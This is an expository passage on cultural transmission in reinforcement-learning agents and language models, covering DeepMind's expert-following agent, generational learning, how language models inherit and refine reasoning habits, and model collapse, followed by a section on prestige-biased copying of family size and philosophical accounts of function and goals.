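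The same circuit in reverse also counted as correct. With *n* spheres, the chance of picking a correct circuit at random is therefore

2 / (*n* − 1)!

which is 1 in 3 for four spheres and 1 in 12 for five. The agent could find the order by trial and error, or it could follow an expert, a scripted bot that knew the order. The bot disappeared at random moments, so an agent that only followed it would then be lost.

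The weights in the agent's neural network, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, were random at first. Reinforcement learning then adjusted them to make actions that led to more points more likely, but the agent received no points for resembling the expert.

The order had to be hidden for this to work. If the agent could see everything that determined its reward, it would learn nothing new from the expert's behaviour, and reinforcement would not favour copying. In an experiment in *The SocialAI School* (2023), agents trained alongside a peer who demonstrated how to use various objects, but they could also work out each object's use by themselves. None of them learned to copy the use of an unfamiliar object.

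### Measuring what an expert contributes

Bhoopchand and colleagues needed to distinguish an agent that remembers what it has seen from one that merely follows. They compared an agent's scores in three conditions: with the expert present throughout (*A*(full)), for the first half of the episode (*A*(half)) and not at all (*A*(solo)). If *E* is the expert's own score, their measure of cultural transmission is

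CT = ½ × [*A*(full) − *A*(solo)] / *E* + ½ × [*A*(half) − *A*(solo)] / *E*

Suppose the expert scores 20. Idealised agents of three types would then have these values:

| Agent | Expert present throughout | Expert present for half | No expert | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows only | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

For the follower, the sum is ½ × 20/20 + ½ × 10/20, or 0.75. The independent agent's value is 0 because the expert makes no difference to its score, however well it plays. A value of 0.75 can be ambiguous. An agent that scores 15 whether the expert stays for the whole episode or half of it, and 0 when alone, also gets 0.75, though unlike the pure follower it has clearly remembered something.

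### From following to experimenting

In a small, flat world with four spheres, the agent went through four phases during training. At first it learned to move around and explored, but scored little. It then discovered that following the expert brought points, and CT rose to 0.75. Next it began to remember the order of the spheres and continue after the expert had gone, which took CT close to 1.

In the last phase, the agent's score kept rising while CT fell back towards 0, because the agent no longer needed the expert. It tried different orders until it found a correct one, then repeated it. It did better than the bot, which always went through the middle of each sphere although touching the edge was enough.

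An agent trained without an expert never reached this stage. It lost points for wrong guesses and learned to avoid the spheres altogether. Learning to copy therefore made possible a kind of individual learning that the agent training alone did not develop, although moving from copying to experimenting took further reinforcement.

### What the agent could not do without

To find out which ingredients mattered, Bhoopchand and colleagues removed them one at a time in worlds with five spheres. One ingredient was a bias towards paying attention to the expert. To create this bias, they also trained the network to predict where the expert was.

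| Ingredient removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Expert | The agent avoided the spheres and scored nothing |
| Memory | It scored nothing |
| Attention bias | It treated the expert as background noise and scored nothing |
| Expert's disappearances | It followed the expert but did not remember the order |

In worlds with hills and obstacles, the agent also needed tasks that became more varied as it improved. A program controlled seven features of these tasks, including the size of the world, the speed of the expert and how often the expert disappeared. Agents trained on the hardest worlds from the start hardly learned, and agents trained on random worlds from the full range did well on only some tasks.

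The program measured CT, making the tasks harder when it rose above 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75. These adjustments kept the agent from becoming independent of the expert, which had happened in the simpler world. So although the designers never rewarded copying, their program kept adjusting the tasks to make copying worthwhile.

According to the supplement to the 2023 article, the agent trained for more than 300 hours, at about four million time steps an hour. That is around 670,000 episodes, or a hundred a day for 18 years.

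### New worlds and wrong directions

After training, the researchers fixed the agent's weights and tested it on new tasks. It had to hold anything it learned during these tests in its memory, which was blank at the start of each episode. The expert was now a recording of a member of the team, who moved less regularly than the bot. In flat worlds with four spheres, the agent reached a CT of 0.85, though the best agents had never trained with four spheres. It could also keep scoring well for several periods of 900 steps after the expert left.

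The agent did less well with five spheres, especially in larger worlds, where a full circuit takes longer to watch and so requires more memory. When six spheres formed a complicated route, it could follow the demonstrator perfectly but couldn't remember the whole route. Only one person provided the demonstrations, so the tests don't show how well the agent would learn from people in general.

Bhoopchand and colleagues borrowed a test from research on animals to check whether the agent was using what the expert showed it. Each circuit had two equally good directions, and the expert demonstrated one of them. In 1,000 trials, every correct circuit the agent completed went in the direction it had seen. The expert's presence therefore did not merely prompt the agent to do something it would have done anyway.

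The agent also copied mistakes. If the expert bot demonstrated a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept repeating it after the bot had left, even though it lost points by doing so. The preprint reports that the agent coped much better with clumsy experts, and could still remember the right order when up to about 30 per cent of the expert's movement was random noise. In training it had met only experts that knew the order, so it had never needed to learn when not to copy. The team suggests training agents with experts that differ in quality and aims, so that the agents learn whom to copy and when to explore.

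### Imitation in a looser sense

The agent learned a route by following a demonstrator and could later find the way alone. This is not imitation in the narrow sense psychologists use, because the agent had no limbs to control and could only travel, turn, jump and crouch. Bhoopchand and colleagues say it solved the correspondence problem, since it turned what it sensed of another's movement into its own movement. But it could do this by heading for the same sphere, which is much easier than working out which muscles produce a smile.

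They also did not test whether the agent remembered a path through the world or the order of the coloured spheres. Moving the spheres just as the expert disappears could show which it was. An agent that had learned the order should still succeed, while one that had learned the path would go to the wrong places.

The agent's success is nevertheless evidence that a learner can acquire the ability to copy others without starting with a mechanism specialised for it. In their commentary *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?*, Leibo, Köster and colleagues (2022) argue that artificial agents need very little built-in bias to become faithful imitators, provided they learn by trial and error in the right environment. This agent still needed its built-in attention bias, without which it learned nothing from the expert.

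Bhoopchand and colleagues call their list of ingredients a "starter kit", and it resembles Heyes's in combining general learning with a tendency to attend to others. The agent also developed specialised parts as it trained. For example, the activity of one artificial neuron indicated whether the expert was present, and the researchers found no such neuron in agents trained without the attention bias. Training can therefore produce specialised machinery, as it does in reading, though here the designers had pushed the network in that direction.

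Other artificial agents need different ingredients to learn from an expert. In *ReLIC* (2024), an agent trained only on its own attempts to find objects in simulated homes could also use an expert's routes. Sixteen demonstrations raised its success rate by 5 per cent. But these demonstrations went straight into the agent's record of past experience, so it did not have to notice an expert or work out what the expert was doing. The DeepMind result shows that one set of ingredients is enough for one kind of task. It doesn't show that babies use the same ones, and the team does not present its agent as a model of child development.

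### Was it a gadget?

Bhoopchand and colleagues take a cognitive gadget to be an ability that an agent can learn purely from individual reward, but Heyes's definition requires cultural evolution. By her standard, an ability that each agent develops from its own successes and failures is individually learned, even if its experience includes an expert. The scripted bot had not learned its behaviour from anyone, and the trained agents did not teach anyone.

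The experiment's three loops at first seem to correspond to genes, culture and individual learning. In the earlier notation, *φ* is how the agent learns and *s* is what it knows.

| Loop in the experiment | What changes | Apparent counterpart | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Network structure, attention bias and range of tasks | Genetic evolution | People chose these deliberately |
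| Training | The weights, *φ* | Culture | The agent learned from its own score, and nobody passed on a way of learning |
| One episode | The contents of memory, *s* | Individual learning | The useful information often came from an expert |

The middle row fails most seriously. The expert supplied routes, which belong to *s*, but the agent learned how to use them through reinforcement. The development of that method therefore depended mainly on *e*, the learner's own experience, rather than on ways of learning that others had passed down. Bhoopchand and colleagues compare the training to a combination of evolution and individual development.

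A closer test of Heyes's hypothesis would need a population of agents in which cultural selection could act on ways of copying. The DeepMind agents did not form such a population, and each agent lost what it had learned from the expert when the episode ended.

### Agents that learn from earlier agents

Bhoopchand and colleagues proposed replacing the scripted bots with previous generations of agents. Cook, Lu and colleagues did this with simpler tasks in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024). In one, an agent had to guess a hidden sequence of digits. In another, it had to visit goals in a hidden order on a small grid, seeing only the nine squares in front of it. In a third, it had to find a short route between cities whose positions it could not fully see.

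In the first version of their method, agents trained with an expert that made mistakes. Each episode had several attempts at the same problem, and the expert became less visible from one attempt to the next. With *K* attempts, numbered from *k* = 0, the chance of seeing it at any moment was

1 − *k* / (*K* − 1)

With four attempts, this gives 100, 67, 33 and 0 per cent, so the agents had reason to learn from the expert early on and had to act without the expert by the end.

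Cook and colleagues then fixed the weights and let the agents form generations. Each new agent started with a blank memory. It watched one or more agents from the previous generation less and less often, then made its last attempt alone. In the digit and grid tasks, later generations did better than a single agent with as much experience as all the generations combined. In the digit task, they also surpassed the imperfect experts from training.

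How well the agents learned depended on how accurate those experts were. In the digit task, agents trained with very accurate experts relied on them too much and made less progress over the generations. If the experts were too unreliable, agents did not learn to use what others knew. The grid task required more accurate experts than the digit task for the best results, though still imperfect ones, probably because finding and following another agent is hard to learn. The overreliance on very accurate experts fits the behavior of the DeepMind agent, which copied errors after training with experts who always knew the answer.

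In the second version, a generation lasted a whole training run. Each new agent started with random weights and saw its predecessors less often as training went on. In the digit task, a single round of learning from predecessors produced better results than training one agent for as long as five generations.

Part of this advantage came from starting afresh rather than from culture. An agent that trains for a long time tends to settle too early on a mediocre solution, and resetting part of its network helped even when it had no predecessors to learn from. Agents with both resets and predecessors did best, so learning from others also helped.

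Over the generations, these agents built up solutions to particular problems, but not better ways of learning from one another. In the first version, every generation had the same weights, so *φ* stayed fixed while *s* improved. In the second, each agent had to learn from scratch how to use its predecessors' behaviour. For the grid task, the program also picked the best agent of each generation for the next generation to watch. Cook and colleagues mention evolving the accumulation process itself as future work.

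Later experiments have varied what agents pass on and to whom. In *Language and Experience* (2025), each agent played a video game for only two lives, then advised the next agent. Over ten generations, performance improved in all eight games that the first generation had not already mastered. In two of these games, later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones, partly because each agent had only one teacher.

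*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) describes simulated agents that learned by observing an expert, without trying to infer what the expert thought or wanted. They still acquired flexible knowledge of how their environment worked, which helped them when conditions changed. A learner can therefore gain more than a fixed series of actions from watching others, even without mindreading.

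*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) reports that people can also learn and pass on what machines discover. Some populations in the experiment began with both human and machine players, followed by several generations of human learners. In 9 of these 15 mixed populations, people in every later generation learned the best strategy, which the machines had found. In the first of these later generations, 90 per cent of people chose to learn from a machine. As in the sorting experiment, being able to favour successful demonstrators helped.

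### When an expert has little to teach

Not all later attempts have succeeded. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, used the DeepMind measure in a world similar to the video game Minecraft, where agents gather materials, make tools and fight off enemies. They counted how many of 22 achievements an agent reached:

| Condition | Average achievements |
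|---|---|
| Expert's own score | 15.84 |
| Agent that never saw the expert | 15.44 |
| Agent that could see the expert throughout | 14.44 |
| Agent that could see the expert for the first 50 steps | 14.68 |

These scores give a CT of −0.056, with a margin of error that includes zero. Ye and colleagues suggest that the agents learned nothing from the expert because they seldom stayed close enough to watch. When rewarded for staying close, the agents followed one another but reached fewer achievements, since they spent less time exploring and gathering.

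A simpler reason may also be that agents that never saw the expert already scored almost as well as the expert, which left little to learn from it. Even an agent that matched the expert perfectly would have had a CT of only (15.84 − 15.44) / 15.84, or about 0.025, which is too small to detect in this experiment. A fairer test would use an expert that could do something the agents could not learn on their own, as the bot in the DeepMind study could.

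The agents in this world did benefit from one another by using what others had built. In groups of four that learned from scratch, more than 90 per cent of crafting table uses involved a table built by another agent. The user could then make tools without first gathering wood for a table. The builder had helped without demonstrating anything, much as people use roads and buildings without learning how they were made.

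## Reasoning habits that language models take from human text

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including accounts of how people worked things out. Researchers can therefore use language models to study whether a learner can pick up a method from a culture, and whether that method affects what it later learns through its own practice.

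### Predicting, practising and learning from a prompt

In the first stage of training, the model goes through text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce

−Σ log *P*(next token | all the tokens before it)

This sum is small when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that people wrote. A model with only this training is a base model.

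Developers then often use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, earning a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Because the model learns from its own attempts, it can't earn a reward for a method it never tries.

A model can also learn while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a prompt explains that a *blick* is a small boat, the model can use the word correctly in its answer. In the earlier notation, the prompt changes *s*, what the model knows about the current task. The fixed weights contain *φ*, how the model learns from a prompt, along with much factual knowledge.

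Nobody designed the first large language models to learn in this way. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) investigated which features of the training data produce the ability. The researchers used handwritten characters from many alphabets instead of words. Each training sequence showed a network eight characters with number labels, then another character whose label it had to predict. A character's label stayed the same throughout training, so the network could either memorise it or look for a matching character earlier in the sequence. To find out which it was doing, the researchers tested it on two new characters labelled 0 and 1 at random, so that memorised labels would not help.

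Networks learned from context when the data resembled language in two ways. Characters came in bursts, as a surname does in a news story, and there were many different characters, each rare. As the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, in-context learning became stronger and memorisation weaker. In-context learning also became stronger when a character could have several labels, as a word can have several meanings. Networks could both memorise and learn from context well if the frequencies of the characters were about as uneven as those of words, where the tenth most common word appears roughly a tenth as often as the most common. The design of the network also mattered, since an older type did not learn from context even with suitable data.

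In some of these networks, the ability weakened as training continued. Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that it could disappear almost completely while the network kept improving at its training task. In 2025 they found that the network had switched to a mixed strategy, in which it still used the context to narrow down the labels it had memorised.

Human text can give a model a way of learning that no writer meant to teach. The same surname often appears several times close together because people write about one thing at a time, not because the repetition helps readers learn. The model's ability to learn this way comes from culture, but cultural selection did not shape the text to teach it.

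### Two models and a number puzzle

People also write down methods on purpose, for example when they show their working in a mathematical proof. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied whether such methods affect how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines some numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is

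(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32

They trained two models with roughly three billion weights each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both did badly at first. After 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent. Qwen's scores began to rise at about step 30, when its answers also became much longer.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers. In the version of the puzzle used here, a solution has to include every number once:

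| Habit | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a result | 25 + 3 + 4 makes 32, but it leaves out the 30 |
| Backtracking | Giving up an approach that isn't working | 30 + 25 is too large, so try subtracting instead |
| Subgoal setting | Dividing the problem into steps | First make 8 from three of the numbers |
| Backward chaining | Working back from the target | 32 is 8 × 4, so the other numbers have to make 8 |

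Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama before training. Qwen verified and backtracked more often as its scores improved, while Llama did little of either throughout. A much larger Llama model showed more of the habits than the small one, but it still rarely backtracked.

These habits would give a model more successes to learn from. Suppose each combination it tries has an independent 5 per cent chance of being right. A model that stops after one combination earns a reward 5 per cent of the time, while a model that notices its mistakes and tries up to ten in the same answer earns a reward about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^10).

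### Giving a model the habits

Two models from different companies differ in many ways, so this comparison could not show that the habits caused the gap. Gandhi and colleagues therefore gave Llama the habits before reinforcement learning, by training it on 1,000 worked examples. They also tried several controls:

| Llama's preparation | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
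| Examples with backtracking, alone or with other habits | Large improvement, up to Qwen's level or above |
| Examples with empty reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length as real reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Examples with all four habits but wrong answers | As good as with right answers |
| Mathematical text rich in the habits | About the same as Qwen |
| Mathematical text with few of the habits | Little improvement |

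The results with filler show that longer answers were not enough. The results with wrong answers show that the model did not need correct solutions in its examples, much as a pupil could learn to check her work from a teacher who makes arithmetic mistakes. Correct answers still mattered during reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for them.

Reinforcement learning also changed the habits, keeping those most useful for this puzzle. When Llama started with all four, it came to verify and backtrack more, but set fewer subgoals and worked backwards less. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing out its checks and tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

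The experiment with mathematical text comes closest to learning from a culture. The habits were rare in 200,000 documents sampled from collections of mathematical web pages. Gandhi and colleagues selected documents with many of the habits and others with few, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets as questions, reasoning and answers. But for the first set only, they told the larger model to include the habits. It may have added habits that were not in the original pages, so the result does not show that the human text was enough.

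### Is this a culturally acquired strategy?

These experiments are an artificial case of a strategy that a learner gets from others and that governs its later learning. In the earlier notation, what others wrote (*c*) changed how Llama learned (*φ*), which determined how much it gained from its own experience (*e*). Llama learned a method from examples and then found the answers by itself, much as a child who has been taught to read can sound out new words. The DeepMind agent instead developed its method through its own rewards and got only the routes from an expert.

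However, the worked examples used to prime Llama came from another language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to use particular habits and avoid others. Claude had probably learned these habits largely from human text, so Llama's link with human culture is indirect. The source of Qwen's habits is also unclear, because Alibaba has not published the model's training text.

The case is an even weaker example of cultural selection. The researchers chose the habits and who would learn them, so the habits did not have to appeal to learners in order to spread. Mathematicians may well have passed on proof-checking because it worked, but the researchers did not study that history.

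### Does practice create strategies or amplify them?

If reinforcement learning can only strengthen habits that a model already has, then the text it learned from limits what it can discover. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* independent attempts is

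pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Invented numbers show how training can improve a model's usual performance while narrowing its range:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 10% | 60% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt | 6% | 30% |
| Average, 256 attempts | Nearly 100% | 50% |

This is roughly what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematical problems, a large base model solved about 9 per cent more than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers checked 25 hard school mathematics problems that a base model had occasionally answered correctly, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for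 24 of them.

In this comparison, training on a stronger model's written reasoning widened a model's range and taught it new ways of reasoning, but practice did not.

Practice can also make very localised changes. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a base model that solved 10 per cent of a set of hard competition problems in one attempt with a trained version that solved 19 per cent. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed. Replacing these tokens, at only about 4 per cent of positions, recovered nine-tenths of the improvement. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered about a third on its own.

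Changing 4 per cent of the tokens can change the strategy substantially. A chess player who follows a grandmaster's advice on two moves in fifty may win a game she would have lost. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not produce the same benefit, so the trained model's choice at each point mattered.

Some researchers object that ordinary mathematics and programming are poor tests, because base models have already seen so much of both. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems that took two to ten operations to solve. On problems of this length, reinforcement learning improved results when the models had one attempt, but not when they had 128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved results on longer problems,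 even when the models had 128 attempts. It worked best on problems the base model could solve only occasionally.

The models also needed some earlier exposure to the kind of story in which a problem was set. Practice helped them apply their skills to such stories when the stories made up just 1 per cent of the first stage of training, but not when they made up 0.1 per cent or were absent.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which methods a model inherited. They invented puzzles in an unfamiliar number system. Some asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. The researchers taught models one or both methods and then let them practise on longer puzzles:

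| Methods in the worked examples | Score after practice |
|---|---|
| Forwards only | About 60% |
| Backwards only | About 50% |
| Both | At least 95% |

Models that had learned both methods from examples at first chose between them at random. With practice, they learned which method suited each puzzle and got better at carrying out the methods. No model that had seen only one method invented the other.

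Other results suggest that models can learn through practice to combine familiar parts in new ways. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also used Countdown, but excluded solutions of the form A ÷ B + C, and longer solutions built from it, from the practice puzzles. The base model could write such expressions but very rarely used them for puzzles that needed them, even with many more attempts than the training used. After practising on other puzzles, models learned to use the missing forms correctly.

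In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues count combinations like this as new skills. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports this view with a model whose earlier training data the researchers knew completely. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the base model rarely solved even with far more attempts, so for practical purposes it had gained a new ability.

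The evidence is more mixed for strategies beyond such combinations. In *OMEGA* (2025), models improved a lot on the kinds of problem they had practised, but their accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a different approach. Liu, Diao and colleagues report in *ProRL* that much longer training uncovered strategies that base models could not reach even with extensive sampling. But according to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the gains from this method eventually shrank, and performance sometimes began to decline.

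Much of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Reinforcement learning clearly helps models choose among inherited methods and carry them out more reliably, and in some experiments it also combined those methods to solve problems that the models could almost never solve before. The evidence that it creates methods from nothing is much weaker. Most human inventions may also be combinations of existing methods. A choreographer, for example, works largely with steps that dancers already know. Many of these experiments used small models and fairly short training, so they do not set an upper limit on what models can discover through practice.

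### What text teaches about false beliefs

Text can also teach a model something about minds. In *Do Large Language Models Know What Humans Know?*, Sean Trott and colleagues (2023) wrote new false-belief stories, in which an object is moved without its owner seeing, and versions in which the owner sees the move. Human readers and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, then completed a sentence about where the owner would look. GPT-3 chose the place that fitted the owner's knowledge about 75 per cent of the time, and people did so about 83 per cent of the time.

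GPT-3 had therefore learned useful information about beliefs without ever seeing a person search for anything. But even though it had trained on more words than anyone meets in a lifetime, its predictions did not fully account for people's answers. Small changes to a story could also mislead models of that period. In the same year, Tomer Ullman described a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Even when the bag was transparent, a model predicted that someone looking at it would expect chocolate.

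Later models do much better on written tests, but their scores don't establish how they reach their answers. Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman argued in 2025 that researchers disagree partly because some ask whether a model's answers match people's, while others ask whether it reaches them by a similar process. The newest commercial models are also poor evidence of what text alone can teach, because their developers have trained them in several other ways.

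In 2026, Trott and colleagues repeated their test with 41 models whose weights are public. About a third were sensitive to what the character knew, and larger models tended to be more sensitive. None fully accounted for the effect in people. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the story used a phrase such as "John thinks" than when it only described where John looked. The difference in people was within the range found in the models, so patterns in language could explain it. This fits the experiment in which sentences with "thinks that" helped three-year-olds with false-belief tasks.

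These results are useful to Heyes as evidence of wealth of the stimulus, which makes it harder to argue that children must inherit an understanding of beliefs. But children hear far fewer words than a model reads, so they may need an inherited bias, or experience of watching people, to learn as much from what they hear. The gap between people and models is consistent with either possibility.

The models give less support to Heyes's idea that children learn about minds through instruction. During prediction training, nobody explains to a model why the owner will look in the wrong place, or adjusts the explanation when the model makes a mistake. The model learns from stories and conversations that people wrote for one another. If children learn in a similar way, overhearing people talk about beliefs could matter as much as being taught about them.

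### Passing methods from model to model

Models can now learn from text written by other models, so methods can pass through several generations of models without a human teacher. People often keep improvements and build on them, which researchers compare to a ratchet, which turns only one way. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) tried to reproduce this with a group of small language models of different sizes and designs.

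In each round, the models independently solved newly generated problems. Every other model in the group then had to approve a solution before it could enter a shared store. The models also ranked approved solutions by qualities such as clarity. Once enough good solutions had accumulated, the models trained on them, and the next round began.

Requiring every checker's approval keeps out many mistakes. If a wrong solution had a 30 per cent chance of getting past each of three independent checkers, it would get past all three less than 3 per cent of the time. This protection is weaker when checkers tend to make the same errors, which may be why mixed groups improved faster than groups of similar models.

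Average scores on four tests of mathematics and science rose by between 8.8 and 18.9 points, depending on the model. Zhuang then removed parts of the process one at a time:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 41.5 |
| Full process | 54.8 |
| Without the shared store | 49.6 |
| Without ranking | 47.8 |
| Without training on the solutions | 45.5 |
| Without checking by other models | 37.8 |

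When the models learned from one another without any check for errors, they ended up worse on average than they had started.

Zhuang connects the process with cognitive gadgets because the models turned shared solutions into skills of their own. The resemblance is only partial, because the researcher designed the checking and ranking, and the models did not inherit better ways of doing either. The models also judged solutions only by whether they seemed correct and clear, whereas people can consider what a speaker knows or wants.

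*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) examines what happens when models repeatedly learn from text written by models. Earlier work had shown that such text becomes less varied, a problem known as model collapse. Guo and colleagues ran chains of ten generations, each time training a fresh copy of the same base model on text from the previous generation. Each generation passed on only its text to the next, much as each child learns a language anew from the people around her.

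Rare features disappeared fastest. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32 per cent of their original diversity, compared with 88 per cent for the most common quarter. Irregular verbs also became regular, so *wrung* became *wringed*. As with the zebra finches' song, learners with the same biases kept changing what they received in the same direction.

The researchers also measured how systematically the text expressed meaning, by calculating how closely similarities in meaning matched similarities in sentence structure. When they passed on all the text, this measure rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations and then fell. By the tenth generation, the result depended on what they had kept:

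| Text passed on | Score in generation 10 |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.31 |
| A random 70% | 0.33 |
| The 70% that did best on tests of meaning | 0.48 |

The tests covered whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether the passage was consistent, and whether a summary kept its meaning. Guo and colleagues attribute the results to two pressures known from experiments with people. Repeated learning favours language that is simple and regular, while the need to be understood preserves distinctions that would otherwise disappear. The text at first became more systematic as it became more regular, but without any check on meaning, it then became too simple.

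Human culture still influenced the chains, however, because each new copy of the base model and the larger model that scored the passages had already learned from human text. Guo and colleagues also tracked features of language rather than habits of reasoning. To test whether a habit such as backtracking can last, researchers could teach it to one generation, train each later generation only on text from the one before, and compare chains that keep text at random with chains that keep correct solutions.

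## Whose goals a culturally trained person pursues

When someone uses a learning strategy from her culture, there are at least three candidates for the agent: the genes that guided the growth of a brain that can learn, the people who passed on the strategy, and the learner herself. It hardly matters which of them we credit with a goal if her learning keeps her healthy, attracts pupils and gets her what she wants, but it matters more if her learning achieves only some of these results.

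### Few children, many followers

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the modern study of cultural evolution, describe such a case in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Copying successful people is often a good way to acquire useful skills. But in modern societies, people who delay having children have more time for study and work, so they are more likely to become teachers, managers or other people whom the young look up to. Young people who copy them may end up having small families too.

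Imagine a girl called Marta who admires a lawyer in her town. The lawyer studied until she was thirty and has one child. Marta goes to law school, works long hours and has one child as well.

Invented numbers show how small families could spread in this way. Suppose that 20 women out of 100 have small families, with an average of half a daughter each, and the other 80 have an average of 1.5 daughters. Each daughter copies either her mother or a prominent woman. The share of daughters who go on to have small families is then

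*p*(next) = (1 − *a*)*b* + *as*

Here *a* is the chance that a daughter copies a prominent woman, *b* is the share of daughters whose mothers have small families, and *s* is the share of prominent women who have them. If *a* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.6, the result is:

| | Small families | Large families |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers | 20 (20%) | 80 (80%) |
| Daughters born to them | 10 (8%) | 120 (92%) |
| Daughters who adopt this family size | 44 (34%) | 86 (66%) |

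With these numbers, small families become more common whenever daughters copy prominent women more than about 24 per cent of the time, even though women with small families produce less than a tenth of the next generation. The rule of copying successful people can also spread if women who follow it succeed more often and advise younger women to follow it.

Some evidence suggests that family size spreads through culture. When births fell across Europe in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the decline often followed linguistic and cultural boundaries more closely than levels of economic development. Heidi Colleran and colleagues (2014) studied 22 communities in rural Poland and found that less educated women had fewer children than expected if they lived among better educated neighbours. But neighbours can influence one another in many ways, so these findings are stronger evidence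 for cultural spread in general than for Boyd and Richerson's account of prestige.

Having a small family might still lead to more descendants in the long run, if a few well-supported children go on to have many children. Anna Goodman and colleagues (2012) tested this with records of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. The descendants of people with small families were more prosperous but fewer in number.

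Marta may have wanted one child, or she may have wanted three and run out of time. Éva Beaujouan and Caroline Berghammer (2019) found that in all 19 European countries they studied, and in the United States, women born in the early 1970s had fewer children on average than women of their generation had intended in their early twenties. If Marta wanted three, her small family may encourage others to have small families, but it is neither what she planned nor what would leave the most descendants.

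### Functions, useful descriptions and represented goals

When people say that genes or cultures have goals, they may mean functions. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in 1984 that a thing's function is, roughly, what earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind has lasted. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. A thing can have a function it never performs. For example, the function of sperm is to fertilize eggs, but most sperm never do.

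Millikan's account also covers what people learn from one another. People's inherited tendency to watch those they admire may have the function of helping them learn skills that improve their chances of reproducing. A culturally inherited rule of copying successful people may have a different function, such as bringing its users success that leads others to learn the rule from them. When Marta has one child, the inherited tendency may be failing to perform its function while the rule performs its own.

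A behaviour's function need not be the animal's goal, even in a simple animal. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. They respond to light, and experiments with lamps can show that they keep the intensity they are exposed to roughly constant. This behaviour probably evolved because it helped them avoid predators, which would make that its function. But if the plankton have a goal, it concerns light.

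We can also talk about goals to make predictions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. People do this with chess computers, and biologists do it when they say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to survive instead. Okasha points out that the bee doesn't really want anything, and that the statement is a convenient way to describe why the behaviour evolved. Gardner (2019) adds that people find some logical problems much easier when the problems concern agents with goals. Biologists who think this way may therefore notice patterns they would miss if they considered only how common each gene is.

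Choosing means to a represented goal is more demanding. The agent must represent an outcome internally and choose actions by their expected effect on it. Okasha describes two tests for this, proposed by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. In the first, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then makes the food unattractive to it. If the rat keeps pressing as before, it is acting from habit. The second test is whether the rat can learn that the food now depends on a different action. Okasha thinks this second requirement is too strict, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn about causes in this way.

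Marta could pass both tests. If she lost interest in being a lawyer, she might stop copying one. If she found that long hours no longer led to promotion, she might copy someone who had found another way. But if she also copied the lawyer's hairstyle and handwriting, whether or not they helped her, her copying would be closer to habit.

| | Function | Useful to describe as having goals? | Chooses means to a represented goal? |
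|---|---|---|---|
| Genes that direct attention to admired people | Probably helping their bearers to learn and reproduce | Sometimes, to work out which variants will spread | No |
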